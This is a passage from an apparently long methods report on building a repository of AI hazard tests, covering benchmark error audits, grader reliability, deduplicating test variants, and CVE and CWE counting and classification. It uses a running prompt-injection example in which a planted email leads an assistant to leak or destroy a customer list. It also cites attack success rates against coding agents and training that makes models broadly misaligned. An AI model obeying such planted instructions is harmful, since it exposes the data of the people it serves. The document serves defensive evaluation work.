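| Humanity's Last Exam, its makers | 200 questions | Auditors disputed the answer | 15.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, its makers | Biology, chemistry and health subset | Experts disputed the answer | About 18%, or 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Humanity's Last Exam, FutureHouse | 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 questions | Experts could not approve the question as released | 73% (46% repaired, 28% left uncertain) |
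| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500 problems, all ones a model often failed | Serious fault in the hidden tests or the description | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | 731 public problems | Broken problem | 27.4% by automated check, 34.1% by human review |

The rates for Humanity's Last Exam differ so much mainly because the auditors counted different things. In the makers' audits, students solved the questions, and everyone involved discussed each flagged error until they agreed. The 15.4% comes from the second of two rounds, after the makers had used the first to clean up the exam. Its sample of 200 leaves a margin of about 5 points either way. FutureHouse compared answers with the scientific literature and put about another 20% in a "nuanced" group. Zhai and colleagues applied the strictest standard. Their 73% includes ambiguous wording, formatting errors and questions they lacked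 the expertise to settle, as well as wrong answers.

Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the original and corrected exams. Correcting the faults raised average accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

Ríos traces the errors to the rule that AI models had to get the questions wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 90% of the sound ones. About 9 or 10 sound questions pass the filter, along with all 5 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 5% to about a third. A hazard repository would make the same mistake if it favored tests that many assistants fail, because many assistants also fail a test whose grader flags harmless responses.

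Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now uses a refined version called HLE-Diamond. Its *AI Model Evaluations* describes the set as 1,000 questions, split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Refining a set should remove errors, but only a random audit of the new questions can show how many remain.

SWE-bench Verified shows that expert review can miss serious faults in a test. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, of those 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but the problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

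OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty problems put that rate at 16% or more of the 500. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, has the same limitation. Its corrections came from questions that one system answered confidently but got no marks for, and the paper says that the overall error rate "remains unmeasured".

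The opposite error, passing work that should fail, is harder to see in an audit of failures. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written code for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers would have rejected much of the code that passed the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some SWE-Bench Pro tests were also too shallow to catch incomplete solutions. The email test's grader could make this error if it searched outgoing mail only for exact entries from the customer list, because an assistant could leak the list in a reworded or encoded form.

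The SWE-Bench Pro audit also gives a rough measure of how well automated review works. The automated check flagged 200 problems and people identified 249, so the check missed at least 49 that people found. Automated review could still help editors decide what to look at first.

### Does it tell safer systems from less safe ones?

SkillSafetyBench clearly separates the best and worst systems. The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Anthropic's Claude Code running the Opus 4.6 model, and in 50.3% against OpenAI's Codex running GLM-5.1. The differences among mid-range systems, and among the most vulnerable ones, are too small to mean much. The three most vulnerable systems failed about 75, 77 and 78 of the 155 cases, and a repeat run could easily change their order.

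A system can also look safe because it isn't capable of much. Attacks succeeded less often against Codex with MiniMax-M2.7 (33.5%) than against Codex with GPT-5.5 (41.8%), but the MiniMax version also completed fewer of the ordinary tasks (17.4%, against 42.6%). Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed 40.0% of them, so low capability doesn't explain its low attack success rate. Hazard scores should always appear next to a measure of how well the system performs ordinary tasks.

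A good way to check whether a test responds to safety is to run the same assistant with and without a protection that ought to help. Jin and colleagues tried this on 60 cases. Adding trusted written rules to Codex reduced successful attacks, though it also reduced the number of tasks completed. Adding runtime guardrails to Claude Code blocked several risky actions but did not reduce the overall attack rate. Reviewers would have to read the transcripts to tell whether the guardrails were weak or the agent found another way to do the harm.

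The method of comparison matters too. Suppose assistants A and B take the same 200 tests, and A fails 20 while B fails 30. If an evaluator treats the two sets of results as independent, the difference of 5 percentage points has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so it could be chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the assistants on each test. If 17 of the failures were on the same tests, then A alone failed 3 and B alone failed 13, and the paired comparison reduces the margin to 3.9 points. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that A did better on this kind of test.

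### Blocking a test or labelling it

A repository could hold back every test until reviewers approve it, or publish every test with a label listing the checks it has passed. The audits show weaknesses in both approaches.

Requiring review before a test counts takes a lot of work and still lets errors through. Three experts reviewed each SkillSafetyBench case, for a total of 465 separate reviews, and OpenAI's audit of 138 problems took at least 828. Three reviewers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 82 faults remained.

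Labels take less effort and keep a promising test visible while people work on it. Zhai and colleagues labeled each of their 689 uncertain questions with a reason for doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it, which is much more useful than a bare "unverified". But labels help only people who see them. Epoch AI marks SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed" on its results page, but someone who reads a score quoted elsewhere won't see that. A repository also can't rely on users to find the errors after publication. The Humanity's Last Exam team paid for error reports until March 2025 and removed the errors that people had correctly flagged, yet FutureHouse still reported its 29% figure that July.

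So a repository should publish tests with labels, as an open register can, but block them from official scores until they pass a few checks:

- The script that always obeys the attack fails, and the script that ignores it passes, in the exact environment that the release will use.
- Two reviewers other than the contributor independently agree that the pass rule matches the named hazard, and that an assistant can't pass by doing nothing.
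- On labelled responses from several systems, the grader's correct catches outnumber its false alarms.
- The record fixes the number of runs, the settings and the grader, including the exact version of any AI model that does the grading.

The grader check is harder to pass when failures are rarer. If 5% of all responses are unsafe, a grader that catches 90% of them can wrongly flag up to 4.7% of safe responses before most of its flags are wrong. If 1% are unsafe, it can wrongly flag only 0.9%. For severe and rare failures, people may have to read every flagged response. Safety decisions often depend on whether a failure rate is below some limit, so it isn't enough for a grader to rank models correctly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading in August, the rankings of models stayed largely the same but scores rose slightly.

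The repository should accept tests with other weaknesses but label them. Reviewers will disagree about how realistic a test is, and a strict rule on realism could keep out hazards they haven't seen before. The repository should also keep a test that every current assistant passes, provided the script that always obeys can fail it, because a later model might fail it too.

After each release, editors should audit a random sample of the admitted tests, including ones that every assistant passes. Developers will report tests that their assistants fail unfairly, but have little reason to report those their assistants pass when they should have failed. If editors fix only the errors that developers report, scores will rise without any assistant becoming safer.

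## Deciding when two tests are the same

A test can pass every check and still distort a score if contributors submit it many times. Suppose a release holds 90 distinct tests and an assistant fails 9 of them. Contributors add one more test that the assistant fails, and enter it 60 times with small changes in wording. The release now has 150 entries, and the assistant fails 69 of them, or 46%. If the 60 copies count as one test, it fails 10 out of 91, or 11%. Editors need a rule for when two tests are the same, and CVE has been revising its equivalent rule for vulnerabilities for over twenty years.

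### How CVE counts flaws

Under CVE's current rules, two flaws should get separate numbers if they are "independently fixable". An older version, the CVE Program's 2018 *CVE Counting Rules*, explains that this means the supplier could have fixed them separately, even if it didn't. If one error in a program can occur only when another does, the two count as a single flaw. A flaw in code that several products share gets one number.

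CVE used to split flaws by type of bug and by affected version, as described in MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005). The paper gives an example of one program with five bugs of two types, spread over two versions and three input fields. Analysts could reasonably have counted anything from one flaw to five, and CVE's rules gave four. But security professionals never agreed on how to define a bug type, and working out the type took a lot of research. In *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, HSSEDI proposed the "independently fixable" rule instead and expected it to cut the time needed to assign numbers by about 10%. Under that rule, MITRE's five bugs would probably get five numbers, provided a programmer could fix each one separately.

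An authority often can't tell which case it is looking at, so the rules include two defaults. If it is unclear whether two flaws can be fixed independently, the authority should assign one number to both. If it is unclear whether two products share the faulty code, it should assign each product its own number.

HSSEDI defended the second default because investigating how codebases are related takes a lot of work. It estimated that skipping this research would miss about six shared codebases a year. Some users would then not know that they had the flaw, and others would deal with the same flaw twice. The two defaults also fit how customers use the numbers. Customers usually install one update per product, so putting two flaws in the same product under one number causes them little trouble. But if one number wrongly covered two products, they might update one and forget the other.

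In September 2023, a mistake of this kind gave one flaw two CVE numbers. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw when Google numbered it as a fault in its Chrome browser, but the faulty code was in libwebp, a library that many programs use to display images. A second number was then issued for the library. Salvatore (2023) asked the authorities involved, on a security mailing list, whether one of the numbers should be withdrawn. According to Help Net Security's *Google “confirms” that exploited Chrome zero-day is actually in libwebp (CVE-2023-5129)* (2023), the second number was soon withdrawn as a duplicate, and the first record was expanded to cover the library. Synack's *The problems with vulnerability reporting* says the mistake caused companies' scanners to miss many other affected programs at first, which reportedly delayed some repairs.

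Authorities can correct a miscount by merging or splitting numbers. When they merge two numbers, they should consider when each was published and how widely people already use it to decide which to keep, and they must reject the other. When they split a number, they assign new ones as needed.

They also have to deal with people who ask several authorities to number the same flaw. The CVE Program's rules advise an authority to ask whether the person has already applied elsewhere, and if so to coordinate with the first authority or send the person back to it. The "dibs" pilot, which runs on GitHub, is partly meant to stop several authorities from numbering the same public flaw at once, according to the CVE Program's Board minutes. Independent groups using AI were already sending duplicate reports by April, according to a message published by Openwall (2026).

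A test repository should ask contributors whether their test duplicates an existing one, but it can't rely on them to find every duplicate, because they can't see the hidden tests. It also shouldn't tell them when a submission resembles a hidden test, because a developer could submit repeated guesses and learn from the replies what the hidden tests contain. It is safer to acknowledge every submission in the same way and check for duplicates internally.

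### Why "independently fixable" suits AI models badly

Under CVE's rule about shared code, a flaw in a library counts as one flaw however many programs include the library. The rule is easy to apply to hazard tests. The email test remains one test however many assistants fail it.

The rule about independent fixes doesn't carry over to AI hazard tests. Suppose an assistant forwards the customer list when the planted message is in English, and also when it is in German. The developer could write a filter for each message, which would make the two failures independently fixable. Requiring the owner's approval before the assistant emails anyone new would stop both leaks. Retraining the model might fix both failures, or fix one and cause a third. The number of distinct failures depends on which repair the developer will choose, and the editors don't know that.

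The effects of retraining are especially hard to predict because it can change behaviour far from its target. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) summarises work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models on insecure code and found that they became broadly misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen even when the harmful examples are a small fraction of the training data. Those experiments added bad behaviour rather than removing it, but the effects of beneficial training can also spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) cites a finding that training for truthfulness improved accuracy outside the subjects used in training.

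In the same paper's experiments, the spread from one subject area to another also followed roughly the same line across model families and sizes, so developers may be able to predict it. Training only a model's last three layers could teach it the intended behaviour without the unsafe spread. If developers could routinely make repairs that narrow, editors might one day be able to count by independent fixes, though they would still need access to the model to check.

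NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that CVE exists to track discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that most attacks on models exploit either normal model behaviour or faults in the surrounding software. It allows one possible exception for a model that someone deliberately poisoned during training, because people can track that specific model.

CVE's first default would make all this worse. Editors would nearly always be unsure whether two failures could be fixed independently, so they would put most of a model's failures under one number.

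### Four ways to compare tests

Editors can instead compare the tests themselves, or the results they produce. Suppose contributors submit three variants of the email test:

- The address variant changes only the outside address to which the assistant should send the list.
- The German variant translates the planted message into German.
- The destruction variant replaces "forward the customer list to" with "destroy the customer list and tell", and gives the assistant a delete function.

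Four possible rules give different answers about whether each variant is the same test as the original. The last row uses invented results, explained below.

| Rule | Address variant | German variant | Destruction variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Different | Different | Different |
| Near-identical text | Same | Different | Same |
| Same hazard and mechanism | Same | Same | Different |
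| Same pattern of failures | Same | Different | Same |

Editors can safely automate the check for tests with identical text. A program can even out capitals and spacing, reduce each test to a short fingerprint, and look for matches. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, builds the fingerprint from the fields that carry an item's meaning. For a hazard test, these would be the user's request, the planted message, the environment and the pass rule. The check misses copies that differ by even one letter.

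**Near-identical text.** A common measure is Jaccard similarity, which compares the short overlapping strings, or "shingles", in two texts:

J = (shingles in both texts) / (shingles in either text)

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models for dangerous capabilities, uses shingles of eight characters and counts queries as redundant at a similarity of 0.80. Suppose the planted message has 307 characters without spaces, which makes 300 shingles if none repeats. Replacing a 13-character address in the middle with another of the same length changes 20 of them. The two messages then share 280 shingles out of 320, so J is 0.875. The original and the destruction variant share 277 out of 328, so J is 0.84. The German message shares almost no shingles with the original. A cut-off of 0.80 would therefore count a leak and a deletion as the same test, and the same leak in two languages as two tests.

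*Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training image generators, uses embeddings instead of shingles because shingles can remove prompts that share a template but differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then scores how close two lists are. A multilingual embedding model would probably match the German variant with the original.

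Choosing a similarity cut-off is difficult. *Fine-T2I* uses 0.8, *SafetyFlow* (2025), an automated builder of safety benchmarks, uses 0.75, and *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) uses 0.90. These numbers aren't interchangeable, since a score depends on the measure and the embedding model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) compared benchmark questions with training data and found that, of the pairs it examined with scores above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates in meaning. If hazard tests behave similarly, automatically deleting tests that score above 0.8 would remove many distinct ones.

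Still, some collections are repetitive by any reasonable standard. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and found that over 45% of them were near-identical to others at a similarity cut-off of 0.95. Because no cut-off is generally accepted, the paper also measured GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a lenient comparison, and found far less duplication there than in AdvBench.

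**Same hazard and mechanism.** Under this rule, the address and German variants are the same test as the original, because in each an outsider's email makes the assistant leak the list. The destruction variant uses the same mechanism but causes a different harm, so it is a different test. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* applies a similar rule to exam questions. Its question-writing model is instructed to treat two questions as duplicates if they test the same concept or need the same method, even if the wording and numbers differ. This rule comes closest to what editors care about, but it needs human judgement and an agreed list of hazards. It also raises a problem MITRE had with bug types, because the result depends on how broadly "mechanism" is defined. A poisoned web page and a poisoned email are the same test if the mechanism is any instruction planted in outside material, but different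 tests if it is an instruction planted in email.

**Same pattern of failures.** *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures how similar two questions are both in their text and in how models perform on them, and argues that each method finds overlaps the other misses. Suppose 20 assistants take the email test and its variants, and 8 fail each one. If the same 8 fail the original and the address variant, the correlation between the two sets of results is 1. If 7 of them also fail the destruction variant, it is 0.79. If only 4 of them fail the German variant, it is 0.17, because chance alone would give an overlap of about 3. Evaluators would then learn something new from the German variant, although it has the same hazard and mechanism as the original.

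Comparing results can be a misleading way to decide whether two tests are the same. Weak assistants tend to fail everything, which makes unrelated tests look alike. A correlation based on 20 assistants is imprecise, and no correlation can be calculated for a test that every assistant passes. New tests have no results to compare.

No single rule can decide whether two tests are the same. A sensible procedure would first use text similarity to find likely matches, since 1,000 tests form 499,500 pairs, too many for people to read. Reviewers would then group tests by hazard and mechanism, and revisit the groups once enough assistants had taken the tests.

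### Incidents, issues and variants

Editors of the AI Incident Database have had to solve a related problem, because one faulty system can harm many people in much the same way. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues call this "multiplicity" in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. A popular chatbot that seldom invents facts can still mislead thousands of people, and editors can't investigate each case separately.

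The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the database's current definitions. An incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. An issue is an alleged harm that hasn't yet occurred or that nobody has yet detected. A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system as a known incident and has substantially similar causes and harms.

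Suppose an attacker tricks an assistant at a real firm into leaking the firm's customer list. A second newspaper article or a later lawsuit about the leak is another report of the same incident. If the same assistant leaks a second firm's list through the same trick, that is a variant. A research paper showing that the trick could work is an issue. The database would not normally record a failed run of the email test as an incident, because a failure that stays inside a test usually isn't one.

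In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed variants to save editors' time. In their example, each time facial recognition at an Israeli checkpoint misidentifies a Palestinian, the case could become a variant instead of a new incident that an editor must research from the beginning. They also proposed identifiers that link each variant to its incident by listing the database's name, the incident number and then the variant number. The second variant of incident 40 would be AIID:40.2.

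The 2026 guide recommends linking two events as "related incidents", rather than calling one a variant of the other, if nobody knows which system was involved in one of them or if their mechanisms differ substantially. Editors may also give a repeat its own incident if calling it a variant would hide something important, such as a different institution's response. A coordinated campaign and one event within it can both have records, but editors shouldn't create a record for every post or target.

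A test repository could borrow most of this. It could number the original email test 412 and the German variant 412.2, and give the destruction variant its own number and link it as a related test. It would have to drop the requirement that variants involve the same system, because evaluators run one test on many systems. Variants would instead share the same hazard and mechanism.

### How much information a family of variants adds

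Variants in a family add less information than the same number of unrelated tests, because their results tend to agree. If all families are the same size, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent tests that would measure the failure rate equally well:

effective tests = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

N is the number of tests, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. When ρ is 0, results within a family are no more alike than any others, and when it is 1, they are always the same. For 1,000 tests in families of 10 with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182.

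A correlation of 0.5 is strong. An assistant that fails 10% of tests overall has a 55% chance of failing a test if it has already failed another in the same family. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 tests as independent would report a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points around that 10%, when the correct margin is 4.4 points.

Adding variants of the same test soon does little to make scores more precise. At a correlation of 0.5, a family of 10 variants gives the same precision as 1.8 independent tests, and a family of any size gives less than 2 would. To make scores more precise, a repository should add tests of new hazards rather than more wordings of the email test.

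*FUSE* corrects for duplicates more simply. It counts 38 of its 200 queries about harmful requests as near-copies of others, all from one source, which leaves 162. It concludes that a margin based on 200 independent queries is too narrow by a factor of 1.11, the square root of 200/162. That is right if each group of near-copies counts only once in the average. But if all 200 queries stay in the average, the largest group, with 12 queries, counts 12 times. If near-copies always gave the same result, the effective number of queries would then be 200² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes (486), or about 82, and the margin would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The real factor depends on how closely the near-copies agree.

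*FUSE* also points out that duplicates don't shift an average in expectation. That holds when duplication is unrelated to the results, but contributors to an open repository have good reason to copy an attack that has just worked, as in the opening example.

### Keeping variants or deleting them

The simplest policy is to keep one test from each family and delete the rest. The main alternative is to keep every test, link those in the same family, and weight them so that each family counts as one test. In the opening example, each of the 60 copies would have a weight of 1/60. If the assistant failed all of them, the family would add one failure and the score would be 10 out of 91, the same as after deletion. If it failed only 15 of the 60, the family would add a quarter of a failure, whereas deletion would record either a full failure or none, depending on which copy the editors kept.

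Variants also show how widely a protection works. If an assistant resists the English message but obeys the German one, its developer can find this weakness only if both tests exist. New wordings also help detect contamination, since a contaminated assistant may pass the published message but fail new versions of it.

A third argument is that an attacker doesn't care about the average. If one wording in 60 gets the customer list, the attacker will use that one. Evaluators should therefore report whether any wording succeeded, alongside the weighted score. They must fix the number of wordings first, or an assistant could look worse only because contributors submitted more of them. If every wording has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 10 will succeed 18% of the time, and at least one of 60 will succeed 70% of the time.

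The main reasons to delete variants are cost and simplicity. Running ten variants costs about ten times as much as running one, but at a correlation of 0.5 it provides less than twice the information. Every variant also needs a working environment and a checked grader. Weights make a score harder to explain and give contributors a reason to argue that their rewording is a new family. Giving each family equal weight removes the incentive to submit more versions of a test to increase its influence, though a statistician might prefer to give large families slightly more weight because their results are more precise.

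On balance, the repository should keep variants that change something an assistant might respond to, such as the language or the position of the planted message. It can run a fixed sample of them in each release to limit the amount of testing. Exact copies and variants that change only an arbitrary address add nothing. Editors can retire these and redirect their numbers to the test they keep, as the AI Incident Database does with duplicate records, so that old references still work.

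Some cases will remain doubtful, and neither of CVE's defaults settles them. Counting 60 copies as separate tests raised a failure rate from 11% to 46%, but grouping 60 distinct failures by mistake would be just as bad, since it would lower a true rate of 46% to 11% and make a dangerous assistant look safe. For these cases, editors should keep separate records so that they can undo a mistake, and they should calculate the score both with the records grouped and with them separate. If the choice changes which of two assistants looks safer, they should publish both scores.

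## Classifying hazards and maintaining the classification

Editors who group tests by hazard need an agreed list of hazards. Users need one too, since a clinic choosing an assistant cares more about its record on medical advice than about its overall score. But people will disagree about where some tests belong, and editors will have to revise the list as new hazards appear. Each revision can change an assistant's score even if the assistant hasn't changed. The CWE project has maintained a comparable list of software weaknesses for twenty years.

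### How CWE is built

CWE describes weaknesses at four levels of detail. One branch runs as follows:

- **Pillar:** improper neutralisation (CWE-707). A program fails to make data safe before passing it on.
- **Class:** injection (CWE-74). The unsafe data changes a command, query or other structured message.
- **Base:** code injection (CWE-94). The message is program code.
- **Variant:** eval injection (CWE-95). The data reaches a function, such as "eval", that runs text as code.

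An entry's level depends on how many of five details it specifies: behaviour, property, technology, programming language and resource. A class usually specifies one or two, a base two or three, and a variant three to five.

MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* recommends choosing a base or variant where possible, and a class only if nothing more specific is accurate. It also recommends classifying a vulnerability by its cause, such as "missing authentication", rather than its effect, such as "gain privileges". The phrase "unauthenticated remote attacker" only describes who can attack, but a hurried reader could mistake it for a weakness in access control.

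Every entry has one of four labels that show whether people should use it to classify real vulnerabilities: "allowed", "allowed with careful review", "discouraged" or "prohibited". MITRE prohibits the use of retired entries and entries that exist only to organise the list.

The same weaknesses appear in several "views", each arranged for different users. The view for software developers groups about 400 weaknesses under familiar programming concepts, and the one for hardware designers has about 100. Researchers can browse the complete list under 10 pillars, or under 22 broader themes meant for studying trends. Another view covers the most common weaknesses in NVD, about 130 in all, and MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes it as incomplete by design. A test repository could use views in the same way, so that a hospital and a bank could each browse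 the tests in an order that suits them without editors having to renumber anything.

### How MITRE split CWE-613

In May 2007 the Web Application Security Consortium submitted an entry on "insufficient session expiration", which became CWE-613. It described websites that let an attacker reuse an old login session. A bank's website has this weakness if a stranger can continue the previous user's session on a library computer.

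Over the years, people used CWE-613 for more than idle web sessions that run too long. Some applied it to sessions that had nothing to do with the web. Others used it for software that fails to end a session when the user logs out, which is a different mistake. According to MITRE's *CWE-613*, there is evidence that people also used it for session fixation, an attack that already had its own number.

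On 28 October 2026, MITRE retired CWE-613 rather than widen its definition to match this usage. It created more precise entries under a new parent, CWE-1462. CWE-1463 covers timeouts that are too long, and CWE-1464 covers sessions that the software fails to end properly. The old page still exists, with "DEPRECATED" in its title, a "prohibited" label, the reason for the change, links to the replacements and a list of 21 dated modifications going back to 2008. MITRE did not reuse the number, so a reader who finds "CWE-613" in a ten-year-old report can still look up what it meant.

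The older records are harder to reclassify. GCVE's *CWE-613* counted 1,091 vulnerabilities under the entry before MITRE retired it, including advisories from the code-hosting site GitHub. A program can't safely move them all to the new numbers, because the old number doesn't show which of the two mistakes each product contains, so somebody would have to read the records.

New records may also keep using the old number. Radical Notion's *CWE-613*, a page on an aggregator site, includes a CVE record dated 25 November 2026, four weeks after the change. The site counts 290 new records for this weakness in 2026, up from 84 in 2025. If numbering authorities follow MITRE's label, the count for 2027 should be close to zero, and anyone who missed the split might mistake the drop for an industry-wide fix.

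### Version 5.0 and the entries for AI

MITRE made this change in version 5.0 of CWE, which also added 16 weaknesses, retired three, and changed the data format. MITRE gave users a draft of the new format eight weeks in advance. It also released the same update in the old format, as version 4.21, so that existing software would keep working. Some of the new information appears in version 4.21 only as notes.

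CWE reports "major changes" to 1,179 of its 1,477 entries in version 5.0, but MITRE counts almost anything beyond punctuation and capital letters as major. Many entries changed only because MITRE renamed "categories" as "groupings", to stop people confusing them with classes. MITRE also marks changes to an entry's name, description or relationships as important, because these are critical to its meaning. A test repository should make the same distinction, so that users know when the definition of a hazard such as "privacy" changes and can ignore minor corrections.

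CWE still has little to offer on AI. In April 2026, version 4.20 introduced a view of 17 weaknesses found in AI products. Thirteen of them are ordinary software weaknesses, and MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* lists four as specific to AI:

- CWE-1039: failing to handle inputs altered to fool a recognition system, such as a doctored image.
- CWE-1426: failing to check a generative model's output against the product's security, content or privacy policy.
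- CWE-1427: prompt injection.
- CWE-1434: settings that make a generative model produce too many errors, such as too much randomness.

Version 5.0 didn't add to these four, but it let contributors record AI-specific stages of development, such as fine-tuning. New entries take time. A MITRE employee submitted CWE-1434 in June 2024, a working group refined it from February to August 2025, and MITRE published it that September. At that point it had no clear examples among CVE records. MITRE's *CWE-1434* suggests this may be because reports concentrate on the damage, or because researchers without access to a product's settings can't find the cause.

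MITRE also acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses behind them. This matters less for hazard tests, because a test can use an attack without anyone knowing why it works. But a repository needs to classify harms, which CWE was never meant to do.

### Two classifications of AI hazards

Version 1.0 of AILuminate sorts its prompts into twelve hazard categories. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice (on health, law, finance or elections), are hazards only in some contexts. Because the list is short, each category has enough tests for a useful score, and most people can understand the categories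 without training.

The MIT AI Risk Repository now holds, by its own count, more than 1,700 risks collected from 65 published frameworks. It classifies each risk under two separate schemes. The domain scheme sorts risks by kind, and had seven domains, such as misinformation, and 23 subdomains as of the repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). The causal scheme records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether they did so intentionally, and whether it happened before or after the system's release.

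The table shows one plausible way to classify three tests. The first is the email test. In the second there is no attacker, and the assistant attaches the customer list to the wrong email by mistake. In the third, the assistant gives a patient dangerous advice about insulin.

| Test | CWE | AILuminate | MIT domain | MIT cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted email | CWE-1427, prompt injection | Privacy | Privacy and security | Human, intentional, after release |
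| Wrong attachment | CWE-1426, unchecked output | Privacy | Privacy and security | AI, unintentional, after release |
| Insulin advice | CWE-1426, unchecked output | Specialised advice | Misinformation | AI, unintentional, after release |

CWE groups the wrong attachment with the insulin advice because the product failed to check the model's output in both cases. This grouping helps an engineer, who might fix both with one kind of check, but not a clinic. AILuminate groups the two leaks together, which suits a customer worried about privacy but doesn't show that only one of them needs an attacker. The MIT scheme shows both that a hazard is a privacy leak and whether it needs an attacker, because it records these in separate columns.

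A test repository should also have one field for the harm and another for the mechanism. It already needs both to group variants of a test. But it shouldn't publish a score for every combination. Twelve harms and eight mechanisms make 96 combinations, so 1,000 tests would average about ten per combination. If an assistant fails one of those ten, its true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 40%.

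Some tests will still fit several categories. Stealing a customer list, for example, is arguably both a non-violent crime and a breach of privacy. The MIT team puts a risk that spans several domains in the most appropriate one, and uses "other" for a risk that spans several causes. CWE allows one vulnerability to have several weaknesses, and version 5.0 added a way to mark two entries as overlapping. Each test needs one main category so that it counts only once in scoring, but extra tags would help people find it.

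### Do people choose the same category?

A classification is useful only if different people apply it roughly the same way. MITRE's guidance says that the industry doesn't yet assign CWE types accurately at scale, but gives no error rate. In a May 2026 podcast, MITRE staff said a common mistake is choosing an entry that is too broad or that MITRE discourages. The Copilot record's move to a broader injection type may be an example.

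A community project called CWE CVE Benchmark plans to measure the problem by collecting records with known correct types and using them to test people and software. It also plans to score how far numbering authorities agree. A flaw would score 100 if, for example, Red Hat, Microsoft and IBM all chose the same type for it. The project's to-do list includes deciding how to calculate this score and what counts as a "known-good" record. These sources therefore give a fair idea of the mistakes people make with CWE, but not of how often they make them.

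In its rules of August 2026, the CVE Program added a clause that temporarily allows a record to omit the type or cause of a vulnerability, according to its published revision history. Omissions are inconvenient for people who study trends, but guesses are worse because they look the same as careful judgements in the statistics. A test repository could likewise publish a test as "unclassified" and leave it out of the category scores until somebody has classified it properly.

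In the MIT repository, a single author classifies all the risks in each update and takes unclear ones to the rest of the team. This takes little work, and one person is probably fairly consistent. But without a second classification of each risk, nobody can use the data to estimate how often two people would agree.

### Agreement beyond chance

To measure agreement, a repository can ask two people to classify the same tests independently. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because they would agree on some tests even if they chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

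kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers sort tests into "privacy" and "fraud", and each puts half of the tests in each category. By chance, both would choose privacy for 25% of tests and fraud for another 25%, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

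The same 80% agreement can give a much higher or lower kappa than this. With twelve categories that both reviewers use equally often, chance agreement is 8.3% and kappa is 0.78. But if the only categories are privacy and fraud, and each reviewer puts 90% of tests under privacy, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is −0.11. In that case, all their agreement is on privacy tests, and they never agree that a test belongs under fraud.

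Kappa also has a margin of error that depends on the sample. If the reviewers in the first example classified 200 tests, the margin around 0.6 would be about 0.11 either way. Editors should also look at which categories the reviewers confused. If 25 of their 40 disagreements in a larger set of categories were between privacy and fraud, rewriting those two definitions would help more than retraining the reviewers on every category.

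The basic formula for kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. This is too harsh for a classification with levels, where choosing "injection" when the best answer is "code injection" is a smaller mistake than choosing "session timeout". CWE CVE Benchmark describes a plan to give partial credit for related types and report results separately for each level. Weighted versions of kappa can also give partial credit.

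Two reviewers with high agreement can still both be wrong, because they may misread a definition in the same way. For example, both could see "unauthenticated remote attacker" and wrongly choose an access-control weakness. Editors therefore also need some tests whose correct category they have settled in advance.

### How reclassification changes a score

Suppose an assistant fails 10 of the 100 tests in the privacy category. Editors then decide that 20 of the 100 tests, including 8 that the assistant failed, belong under fraud. The privacy category now has 80 tests and 2 failures, so the assistant's failure rate there drops from 10% to 2.5%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. The editors may still have been right to move the tests.

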